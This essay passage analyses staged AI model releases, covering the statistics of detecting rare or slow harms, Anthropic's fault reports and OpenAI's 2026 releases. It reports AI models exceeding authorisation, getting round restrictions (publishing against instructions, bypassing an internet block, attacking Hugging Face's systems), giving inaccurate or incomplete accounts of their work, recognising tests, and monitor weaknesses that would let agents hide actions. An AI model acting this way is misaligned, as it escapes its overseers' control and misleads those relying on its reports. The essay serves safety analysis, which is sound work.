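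These advantages apply mainly to gross faults. Subtle faults are harder to find because there is no word to count. Evans described a case he calls value leakage. When users asked Anthropic's model Claude how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst, it gave lower estimates to those who mentioned that they might invest in Anthropic, but not to those who mentioned Google or OpenAI. Any one of these estimates would look reasonable. To find the bias, someone would have to suspect that the company mattered, then ask the same question many times, changing only the company.

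A fault in values is also harder to filter out of the data than a word is. Even with words, OpenAI had to work out that mentions of pigeons were a tic while most mentions of frogs were appropriate. In another experiment by Evans's team, which he described to Qureshi, 90 of the training examples contained harmless biographical facts, such as a favourite composer. Together the facts matched Adolf Hitler, and the trained model called itself Hitler and expressed his political views. A filter that checked the examples one at a time would have let them all through.

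People may also disagree about whether a subtle change is a fault, or may like it, as many users liked GPT-4o's flattery. Developers will probably catch most obvious faults before the faulty model has written much training data, so most faults that pass through several generations are likely to be subtle. OpenAI took about four months to trace a habit that it could count with a text search. If a bias took a year to recognise and new versions kept appearing every six weeks, eight or nine versions could inherit it.

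## What a small first release can and cannot reveal

OpenAI's staff noticed GPT-5.5 mentioning goblins as soon as they tested it, but by then they knew what to look for. Staged deployment might also catch faults nobody has thought of. A large company's first group of users can include millions of people, enough to show very rare faults. But harm may take longer to appear than the trial lasts, and someone has to measure the right thing to notice it.

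### Forms of staged deployment

Developers can hold back or compare a new version in several ways, and they often combine them.

- **Internal use.** Staff use the new version in their own work. They can report faults in detail, but there are few of them and most are unusually good with computers.
- **Invited testers.** Customers, researchers or safety specialists get early access. They look for faults because they know they are testing, but they don't use the model as ordinary people do.
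- **A small random share of users.** The developer gives the new version to perhaps 1% of users. Engineers call this a canary group, after the birds that warned miners of poisonous gas. Because chance decides who is in it, any large difference from other users probably comes from the new version.
- **A soak period.** The developer waits even if the early results look good, so that slower faults can appear.
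- **A long-term comparison group**, or holdout. Most users get the new version, but a small random group keeps the old one for months.

A holdout preserves the comparison with the old version that a full release would destroy, but it doesn't protect most users, because they already have the new version. These methods fail if the developer misreads the results, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it took users' liking for a flattering GPT-4o as a sign of quality.

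*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes the time between release stages as an opportunity to watch for misuse and study possible harms. Stages have no standard length, and substantial research on social effects generally takes weeks or months, sometimes years.

### GPT-2 and models that nobody can recall

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 is a well-known early example. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) lists fake news, impersonation by email and abusive social media posts among the company's worries. OpenAI released four sizes of the model over nine months, from the smallest in February, with 124 million parameters (the numbers in the model's file), to the largest in November, with 1.5 billion. The stages limited how capable the public model was, but they didn't limit how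 many people could use it, because anyone could download each size.

Between release stages, OpenAI worked with outside researchers. A team at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text, and the three larger sizes scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. OpenAI took the small difference between the top two scores as a reason to release the largest model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could train GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse by November, but acknowledged that it couldn't know of every threat.

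MIT Technology Review reported that some AI researchers considered the staged release of GPT-2 a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt. The fact that OpenAI saw little misuse doesn't settle the argument, because it would have seen little if the model was harmless, if people hid what they did with it, or if the delay gave others time to prepare. The delay could also help only for a limited time, because by August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model.

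GPT-2 was an open-weight model, which people could download and run on their own computers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts GPT-4o, which OpenAI rolled back, with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with over 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI could stop distributing gpt-oss-120b, but it couldn't remove the copies people already had. NTIA, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, makes the same point about Mixtral 8x7b, which the French company Mistral released through a network where users share files directly with one another.

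Staged release therefore matters most for open-weight models, since the developer has to find a fault before publishing the weights. It can first run the model on its own servers, where it can monitor use and withdraw the model. This works only if the weights stay secret. Stability AI tried this in 2022 with its image generator, Stable Diffusion, but someone leaked the weights 12 days after the hosted version appeared.

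A hosted trial also tests only the original model, whereas people who download a model can retrain it. Casper and colleagues report that people have retrained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. A developer could learn about some of the effects of retraining before release by letting customers retrain the model on its servers. Another option is to give users most of the model and keep the rest on a server. Users would then need the developer to run the model, but communication with the server would slow it down, and researchers don't yet know how easily someone could reconstruct the missing part of a large model.

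### How many users a developer needs

Suppose a fault has probability *p* of showing itself in each exposure, and exposures are independent. The chance of seeing nothing in *n* exposures is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*)

The chance of never seeing the fault falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, so a developer needs about 3/*p* exposures for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Drug researchers use the same result in reverse. If nobody in a trial of *n* patients has a particular side effect, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/*n*. This is the "rule of three", which medical writers have discussed since 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

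ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so a release to 1% of them would have reached 5 million people. A fault that affects one user in 100,000 should appear about 50 times among those 5 million, and would probably appear at least once among 300,000. A fault that never appears among the 5 million could still affect as many as 3 in 5 million users, or 300 of all 500 million.

Many harms also happen without the fault, so the developer has to detect a rise rather than a first case. Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, give the usual rule for the number of users needed in each of two groups. For a harm that a user either suffers or doesn't, it is approximately

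*n* = 16*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

where *p* is now the average rate in the two groups and *d* is the difference between them. With this many users, a real difference of size *d* has an 80% chance of showing up as statistically significant. If there is no difference, the risk of a false alarm is 5%.

OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Suppose a new version raised that share to 0.08%. Then *p* would be 0.00075 and *d* would be 0.0001, so the developer would need about 1.2 million users in each group to detect the change. With 500 million users, a 1% stage would include 5 million, which is enough to detect this increase of 50,000 people a week.

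The rule assumes independent observations. Conversations with the same person tend to be alike, so a developer that counts conversations as if each came from a different person will think it has more evidence than it does. Zhou and colleagues, who worked at Apple, describe a real test that would have taken one week by the ordinary formula but needed four once they allowed for this. The figures of 0.07% and 0.08% are shares of users, not conversations, so the calculation above avoids the problem.

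Detection errors further increase the number of users needed. OpenAI says its system has to tolerate some false positives to find enough of the real cases. If the system wrongly flags 0.1% of users in both groups, the false positives don't create a difference between the groups, but they make a real one harder to see. The developer then needs about 2.8 million users per group. If the system also misses half the real cases, the developer needs 8.8 million per group, which is between 1% and 2% of ChatGPT's users. The problem is worse if the new version changes how people write, because the system might then make more mistakes in one group than in the other and produce a difference that isn't real.

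So a company with hundreds of millions of users will seldom have too few to detect a small change. A start-up with 100,000 users couldn't detect the rise from 0.07% to 0.08% even if it tested the new version on half of them.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends that when a trial found no harm, reviewers ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, how many patients they studied, and for how long. A developer with 5 million people in its first stage still has to show how thoroughly it looked for harm and for how long.

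### How long the harm takes to appear

Suppose a fault eventually harms some users, half of them within 180 days. If the hazard is constant, meaning that each person who is going to be harmed but hasn't been yet runs the same risk every day, the share of the harm that has appeared after *t* days is

1 − 2^(−*t*/180)

In the first two weeks, the fault harms about 5% of the people it will eventually harm. In a large group, that might be enough for a developer that knows what to count to notice it. For example, if the fault eventually harms one user in 1,000, it will harm 5,000 of the 5 million people in a 1% stage, about 260 of them in the first two weeks.

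Assuming a constant daily risk is probably too optimistic for harms that build up, such as dependence or a gradual loss of judgment. If the daily risk grows with the square of the time, and half the harm still appears within 180 days, the exponent *t*/180 becomes (*t*/180)³. Only 0.03% of the harm then appears in the first two weeks, affecting one or two of the 5,000 people.

| Length of the stage | Harm visible, constant hazard | Harm visible, growing hazard |
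|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 5% | 0.03% |
| 30 days | 11% | 0.3% |
| 90 days | 29% | 8% |
| 180 days | 50% | 50% |
| 1 year | 75% | over 99% |

Including more users can partly make up for a short first release if each user's risk of harm stays constant over time, but it hardly helps if the harm takes months of exposure to develop.

### What online platforms have learned from short tests

Websites began running A/B tests long before AI companies did, and their tests are also mostly short. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) summarise a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities in *Evaluating for the Long Term*. They cite a survey of 13 organisations in which most tests lasted two weeks or less, and they say a similar problem may arise when a company changes a chatbot's model or system prompt.

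Most of the experts thought that a change which looks good in the short run rarely turns out to be bad in the long run. Microsoft's researchers couldn't find any test in which a significant result in one direction later became significant in the other. At Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 tests. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), the Netflix study, suggests that a company gains more by running more, shorter tests than it loses in reliability.

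There are exceptions, and they are fairly similar to the problem of flattery. Facebook switched off some of its protections against clickbait and other low-quality content for a random group of users. After one month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. YouTube made "trashy" videos less prominent. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the comparison group. Sigerson and colleagues say that such reversals are more common when a company changes signals of content quality. Flattery is probably similar to clickbait, since people like both at first.

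Effects can also shrink without reversing. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) describes the novelty effect, in which users respond strongly to a feature because it is new. At Pinterest, a change to notification badges raised the number of daily users by 7% at first and by only 2.5% later. Even a soak period of a few weeks helps developers account for this effect if they give more weight to the later results.

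The reassuring results are weaker evidence about AI models than they seem. Two months is short, and the platforms mostly measured how much people used or paid for a service. Someone who became dependent on a chatbot would count as a success by that measure at both two weeks and two months. Companies also tend to stop a test early when its effect is very large, so the long tests are not representative. Sigerson and colleagues say that systematic evidence about how effects develop is scarce.

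### Anthropic's two fault reports

Anthropic has published two unusually detailed accounts of faults that reached its users. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers August and September 2025. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, about the company's programming tool, covers March and April 2026. The six faults they describe made Claude worse at its work but didn't change what it treated as good or important.

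| Fault | Introduced | Noticed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | complaints in early August, investigation in late August | fix deployed from 4 September |
| Stray foreign characters and coding errors | 25 August 2025 | by 2 September | 2 September |
| Software error in choosing the next word | 25 or 26 August 2025 | by 4 September | 4 to 12 September |
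| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March 2026 | complaints soon after release | 7 April |
| Claude lost its earlier reasoning after a break | 26 March 2026 | cause confirmed after more than a week | 10 April |
| Instruction to keep replies short | 16 April 2026 | by 20 April | 20 April |

The first fault was an accidental small release. For 24 days it affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, one of Anthropic's models. On 29 August, engineers changed how they distributed traffic between servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of requests. About 30% of people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Anthropic did not say what overall share of traffic the other five faults affected.

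Anthropic said of both episodes that the first complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose 1% of users complain in an ordinary week, and the fault triples that rate among the users it affects. Total complaints would rise by only 1.6% if the fault affected 0.8% of users, which nobody would notice, but by 32% if it affected 16%.

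But if the engineers had known which users had the fault, they could have compared a complaint rate of 3% with one of 1%, and fewer than 800 users in each group would have been enough. They couldn't, because they didn't know that two groups existed. In a deliberate staged release, the developer can make this comparison because it records who has which version.

Overlapping faults made the complaints harder to interpret. In 2025 each fault produced different symptoms on different systems, and once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the same conversation tended to go there too, so some people had repeated problems while others noticed none. Anthropic knew that complaints were increasing online but had no clear way to connect them to particular changes. In 2026 the three changes again affected different groups of users at different times, so together they looked like a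 general decline.

Staff missed the 2026 faults in their own use partly because many of them weren't using the public version. The fault that made Claude lose its reasoning appeared only after a session had been idle for over an hour. An internal-only experiment made it harder to reproduce, and an unrelated display change hid it in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. It had also passed human and AI code reviews and several kinds of automated test.

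The instruction to keep replies short had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, and one showed a 3% drop in performance. A drop that small is easy to miss. If the share of tasks a model completes falls from 70% to 67%, a developer needs about 3,800 tasks per version to detect the change reliably. A test with 500 tasks would reliably detect only falls of about eight points or more. More weeks with the original tests would probably not have helped.

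Anthropic, by contrast, lowered the default reasoning effort on purpose. Its tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits for most tasks, and it thought users would accept the trade-off. Many complained, but most kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to find. Asking some users to compare the two settings before the release might have revealed which they preferred.

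An outsider did much of the comparison the company had lacked. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 uses of software tools. She found that Claude had shifted from studying code first towards editing it immediately, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic doesn't confirm all her claims in its report, but the symptoms she described closely match the faults the company found.

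In 2025 Anthropic released changes to small canary groups first, but its evaluations did not detect the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company responded with more sensitive evaluations, plans to run evaluations continuously on the live system, and better tools for investigating complaints. In 2026 it promised to have more staff use the exact public version, to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt more broadly, and to add soak periods and gradual rollouts for any change that might make the model less capable.

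These remedies fit the causes. A gradual rollout lets engineers compare users who have a change with users who don't, and a soak period would have given the fault in idle sessions time to show up. But the six faults were fairly easy to notice, because their symptoms appeared within days and users disliked them and said so. A developer can't count on early symptoms or complaints from users when the change is to a model's values.

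### Faults that nobody measures

Suppose a new version of a model makes people slightly less willing to hear criticism from their friends. The developer could release it to 1% of users or to 50% without noticing this effect, because no company routinely tests for it. OpenAI did not routinely test for emotional reliance on ChatGPT until late 2025.

A developer doesn't have to think of the right measure in advance, provided it keeps a comparison group and a record of what happened. If someone suspects a fault eight months later, researchers can devise a measure and apply it to both groups. They can also ask people in both groups about their lives outside the chatbot, which conversation logs can't show. Meanwhile, staff can read random conversations without a checklist and look for anything odd. Privacy limits how much they can read and store. Anthropic said its privacy controls had made the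 2025 faults harder to investigate, though most users would presumably want to keep those controls.

Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment, and they know of at least seven platforms that have tested a single feature for three months or more. However, a long-term comparison group for an AI model has several weaknesses.

- **The new version keeps changing.** If a developer updates its model every six weeks, a year-long comparison covers eight or nine updates. It can show that something went wrong but not which update caused it. The developer could leave a separate group behind at each update. Nine groups of 1.2 million would be about 2% of 500 million users, but the company would have to keep nine old models running.
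- **People leave.** A user who goes into hospital stops sending messages, and so does one who gets bored. The logs look the same, so researchers would have to contact people who have stopped using the product.
- **The old version may have the same fault.** The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored, for example, might have looked fine next to the one it withdrew.
- **Withholding an update has a cost.** If the new version gives better medical advice, the comparison group goes without it for as long as the experiment lasts.

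I think these are reasons to design the comparison carefully, not to skip it. Even if the comparison couldn't show which update caused a problem, the developer would know to start looking.

### Effects that appear only at scale

Some effects appear only when most people use a model. If 1% of job applicants have an AI model that writes excellent cover letters, they may get more interviews, but if everyone has it, employers may stop reading cover letters. A model that nudges people towards one political opinion could change what newspapers and parties treat as normal, but only if it reaches a large part of the public. Releasing a model to a random 1% of users can't reveal either effect, because most people around them still have the old version.

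A developer could instead release the new version to everyone in some towns and nobody in others. Effects that depend on neighbours, schools or local employers could then appear. But the comparison is now between towns, so the number of towns matters more than the number of users. The general form of Zhou and colleagues' rule is *n* = 16σ²/δ², where *n* is the number of units needed in each group (here, towns), σ is the standard deviation of whatever the researchers measure, and δ is the difference they want to detect. If the rate of some harm normally varies between towns with a standard deviation of 0.02 percentage points, and the new version raises the rate by 0.01 points, the researchers need at least 64 towns in each group, even if every town has a million users.

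Comparing places that have the release with similar places that don't is feasible for towns but not for countries, because too few countries are similar enough. Effects on a national election or a whole profession would stay hidden until the release was nearly complete. The developer could still widen access slowly and keep watching, so that it sees such an effect at 30% or 50% of users instead of 100%.

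### Tests and graders that give false reassurance

A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested, so good results on prepared questions don't guarantee good behaviour in ordinary use. A small release to real users helps with this problem if the developer judges the new version by those users' conversations as well as by prepared tests.

People can't read millions of conversations, so developers use AI models to grade them. If the grader learned from the same examples as the new version, it may share its faults and give high marks to flattering replies. Adding users would then only produce more conversations for the biased grader to score too highly.

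Anthropic's second report describes how the company asked two of its models to review the code that had made Claude lose its reasoning. Opus 4.7 found the error when Anthropic gave it enough of the surrounding code, but the older Opus 4.6 didn't. So two models from one developer can miss different things. However, the test measured skill at finding bugs, so it is only weak evidence of whether the two models would share a mistaken value.

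A developer can reduce the risk by using a grader from another company, although models from different companies may have learned some of the same faults from similar text. The developer can also ask people to check a random sample of the conversations the grader approved. If they read 3,000 and find nothing wrong, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about one bad conversation in 1,000. That limit holds only if the readers would recognise the fault, and even the clinicians who judged difficult conversations for OpenAI often disagreed with one another.

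## Staged releases of frontier models in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released several of their most capable models in stages, mainly because they feared people would use them for cyberattacks. OpenAI also paused one model while its own staff were using it, and withheld another because of how it behaved.

### A long-running model that OpenAI paused

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI let a limited group of staff use a model built to work alone for hours or days. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model failed in ways the company's tests had not covered. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. It also sometimes took a series of steps that each looked acceptable but led to a result nobody would have approved.

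OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It found that its models tended to lose track of instructions during long tasks, and trained this model to remember them better. It also built a monitor that follows a whole task instead of judging one action at a time, and can stop the task and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access several weeks before it published its report on 20 July.

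This is the clearest 2026 example of a small first stage revealing a faulty disposition. But only OpenAI judged the result, and the replay was a fairly easy test because the company had designed the safeguards with those failures in mind. OpenAI's report also doesn't give the length of the first trial or of the pause, so we can't calculate the detection delay.

In one failure, an OpenAI model published a research result that staff had told it to report only internally. The instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post results on a public website, and the model got round a restriction to do so. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen the method, and several later record-setting entries used it. The method was useful and harmless, but OpenAI could not have recalled it if it had been dangerous.

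### GPT-6 Astra: a first stage of about one day

On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "Critical" level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities. Models at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems and exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until the right safeguards were in place. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of its hacking ability.

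On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was at the Critical level and that its safeguards were now good enough for release. The safeguards had to address both attacks by people using Astra and harmful actions by Astra that nobody had authorised. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company also introduced alignment tests that could block internal use, followed by a period of restricted use before more staff could use Astra models as coding agents.

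The public stages were much shorter. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, said on 3 September that a limited set of organisations would get the model that day and all paying ChatGPT users "over the coming days". Businesses came first so that they could fix weaknesses in their own systems, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). One day later the rollout had reached Business and Pro customers, according to Hall's *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Notebookcheck reports that an OpenAI manager said the same day that it had also reached the cheaper Plus plan. By 8 September Amazon was selling access to any business using its Bedrock service, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

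A business can't fix many weaknesses in a day. OpenAI put a longer-lasting restriction on what Astra would do, keeping the model's most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers. That protects against misuse but doesn't show whether the ordinary version has a bad disposition.

Many people kept an older model. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s most powerful AI model is now available*, Plus subscribers could use Astra for work tasks and coding but not in the ordinary chat window, and free users had no date for getting it. These people would make a poor comparison group, though, because access wasn't random.

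OpenAI tested Astra's dispositions mostly before the release. One test was based on a July incident in which OpenAI agents taking a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI gave models very hard security tasks and checked whether they attacked the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship, did so in 56% of the tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

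An outside tester got a less reassuring result. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported in late September that the UK government's AI Security Institute had found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. Both results could be correct, because a model can respect limits in one kind of test and ignore them in another. Six days after the release, when Astra was already on general sale, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

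### GPT-6.1 Astra: withheld for its behaviour

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but announced on 28 September that it had shelved the model. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor. The model sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and it tended to exceed what the user had authorised without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point. Mint adds that the model was less likely to give up on difficult tasks, so OpenAI had to choose between a more persistent model and a more restrained one.

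These faults are close to faults of value because they concern honesty and respect for other people's decisions. OpenAI caught them before any customer had the model, whereas in April 2025 it had released the flattering GPT-4o despite its testers' unease. Holding the model back also had a commercial cost. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* notes that Anthropic launched a new model on the same day, just before OpenAI's annual developer conference. But the cost was limited, because OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra while it worked on a replacement.

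That replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, 50 days after the announcement. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the model went to paying ChatGPT users, the coding tool Codex and outside developers on the same day. So OpenAI skipped even the one-day stage it had used for GPT-6 Astra.

SecureBio, an outside group that studies biological risks, received access to the model on 26 October, 22 days before the release. In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio describes an early variant that rarely refused one set of dangerous biology requests when OpenAI switched off the separate filters that normally block them. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused all of these requests. Variants with the full safeguards had refused them throughout, so the public would probably have been protected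 anyway, but the repair added a second layer of protection.

SecureBio's work shows that three weeks can be enough for an outside group to find a fault and for the developer to correct it. However, the group knew which requests to try, and a refusal is easy to recognise. A slight tendency to mislead users would have been harder to find in that time.

GPT-6.2 Astra may have had a fault similar to one of the two that kept GPT-6.1 off the market. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the system card as saying that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. The comparison is with GPT-6 Astra rather than GPT-6.1, so we can't tell whether GPT-6.2 was more honest than GPT-6.1 or whether OpenAI accepted a similar fault the second time.

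The blogger also worries that the tests are becoming less informative, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. This makes the similar scores less reassuring and gives OpenAI a reason to watch real use for longer, but the company released GPT-6.2 Astra to all its paying users at once.

### Claude Mythos Preview: about two months

Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, then released a public model of the same class in June. The restricted stage lasted about two months, much longer than Astra's. Semafor describes the Astra and Mythos releases as similar and says Mythos's capabilities had drawn scrutiny from regulators. On 3 September, the day Astra came out, the Pentagon reaffirmed its ban on Mythos.

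Two months gives selected organisations time to use a model on real projects and report what goes wrong. But the June release was a different version in the same class, so its users could encounter faults the first group never saw. Computer security organisations would also be unlikely to notice how a model affects someone who confides in it every night.

The table gives the main stage in each case.

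| Model | Who had it | Length | Main concern | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | some OpenAI staff | not published | unauthorised actions | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | selected organisations | about 1 day | computer attacks | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's testers | never released | dishonesty and unauthorised actions | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | outside testers | 22 days for SecureBio | biological misuse | OpenAI |
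| Claude Mythos Preview | selected organisations | about 2 months | computer attacks | Anthropic |

In the two releases that went to selected customers first, the developer was mainly concerned with dangerous capabilities. OpenAI checked its model for bad dispositions internally, so the observers whose values had not changed were its own staff, its older models and a few invited testers.

### OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

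OpenAI's general policy, which it calls iterative deployment, is to release a model to a limited group, learn from what happens, improve the model and its safeguards, and then widen access. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) lists this as one of the principles of its security programme, which gave verified specialists a version of GPT-5.4 with fewer restrictions. GPT-5.6 also began with a limited preview, during which OpenAI continued testing.

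The argument for staged releases is that test conditions never exactly match real use, and no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model might do. A developer therefore needs to monitor the model in use while few people have it. Each failure can then become a test for later models. OpenAI says that when its long-running model improved on tests built from real incidents, it also behaved more safely in use.

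The developers' tests missed both the goblin habit and the faults in Claude Code, which supports the first part of this argument. But developers also have to wait long enough to learn from a small release. Selected organisations had Astra for only a day, so OpenAI could learn much less from that release than from the internal trial it used as its example.

The policy also relies on monitors detecting what the model does. OpenAI reported no serious attempts to get round its safeguards for several weeks after it restored access to the long-running model. In October two outside groups that evaluate AI safety, METR and Redwood Research, disclosed weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security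 overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected the safeguards on its public products, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. Nothing in the article suggests that the long-running model hid actions this way, but because agents could have evaded the monitors, OpenAI's report of no serious attempts is weaker evidence that there were none.

### Risk before anyone outside has the model

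In a staged deployment, developers treat internal use as the safest stage because it involves the fewest people. This makes sense when the risk is that a model flatters its users, since the harm depends on how many people read the replies. It makes less sense for a model that can act on other computers by itself, because one badly supervised test can harm people who have never used the model.

The Hugging Face incident happened during internal testing, and one of the models involved was unreleased. OpenAI has since deactivated it. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI didn't know about the break-in until a week after it happened. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI says it believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. If so, the unreleased model was more dangerous inside the company than it would have been if released with those safeguards.

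OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) accepts that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. The company paused part of its training for two weeks and extended its monitoring to all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools. The monitors should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they should stop the work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

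On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training got round a block on internet access and contacted a public chatbot. Monitoring detected this after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint. That was far faster than a week, but slower than the company's target for stopping a run. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models for 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

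Automated monitoring sped up detection here because OpenAI had already forbidden contact with the internet, which a computer can check for. No comparable signal exists for a model that is slightly too eager to agree with people.

### How competition affects the stages

A developer that waits loses customers to rivals, while the benefits of waiting go mostly to other people. The pressure to stop waiting built quickly during Astra's release. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout* reports that OpenAI's chief executive apologised after paying customers complained that they couldn't use the model yet. OpenAI also promised to top up their usage allowance for each day they waited, which gave the company a direct reason to keep that stage of the release short.

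Despite competition, OpenAI delayed Astra for several weeks, withheld GPT-6.1, and joined Anthropic in saying that the industry should slow down. But each time it held back a model, it had not yet firmly offered that model to customers. After OpenAI had launched Astra and publicly praised it, even a few days of waiting led to an apology. A developer may therefore find it easier to lengthen the stages before a launch than those after it, although one company's experience can't establish a general rule.

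The pressure continued in November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money. A longer trial would have been expensive at that moment, though this doesn't show that OpenAI rushed the release.

### Rules and outside checks

The Preparedness Framework was the main rule that slowed Astra. It requires safeguards for a model at the Critical level both during development and before release. OpenAI met this requirement by judging that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. The framework didn't require OpenAI to keep the model with a small group for any particular number of days. OpenAI wrote the framework and decides whether a model satisfies it. In August, the company said it would revise the framework.

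The outside evaluators could inform this decision but didn't make it. For instance, SecureBio found a weakness, and OpenAI chose to repair it. In June, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and asked a court to stop it from releasing new models without external safety checks, according to Asianet Newsable. That would give outsiders part of the decision, but an outside check doesn't by itself set a minimum waiting time, and an inspector who gets a model for two days can miss a slow fault just as easily as the developer.

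### How the stages compare with detection delays

Astra's first public stage was shorter than the detection delay for any of the faults in earlier sections. OpenAI took about three days to recognise GPT-4o's flattery, and Anthropic took between four days and more than three weeks to notice or start investigating several of its coding faults. The two months between Mythos Preview and the public model would have been long enough to detect all of these faults, provided that the first users had encountered and reported them.

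OpenAI took about four months to recognise the goblin habit as a fault, and it recognised emotional dependence on ChatGPT only gradually over more than half a year, so two months would not have been enough to recognise either. If half of a slow harm appears within 180 days at a constant daily risk, about 0.4% appears in the first day and 21% in the first two months. Recognition took far longer in the human cases. Americans, for example, took more than 60 years to recognise eugenic sterilisation as a moral error.

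GPT-6.2 Astra came out 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, so a fault that took as long to recognise as the goblin habit could have reached the newer model before anyone recognised it.
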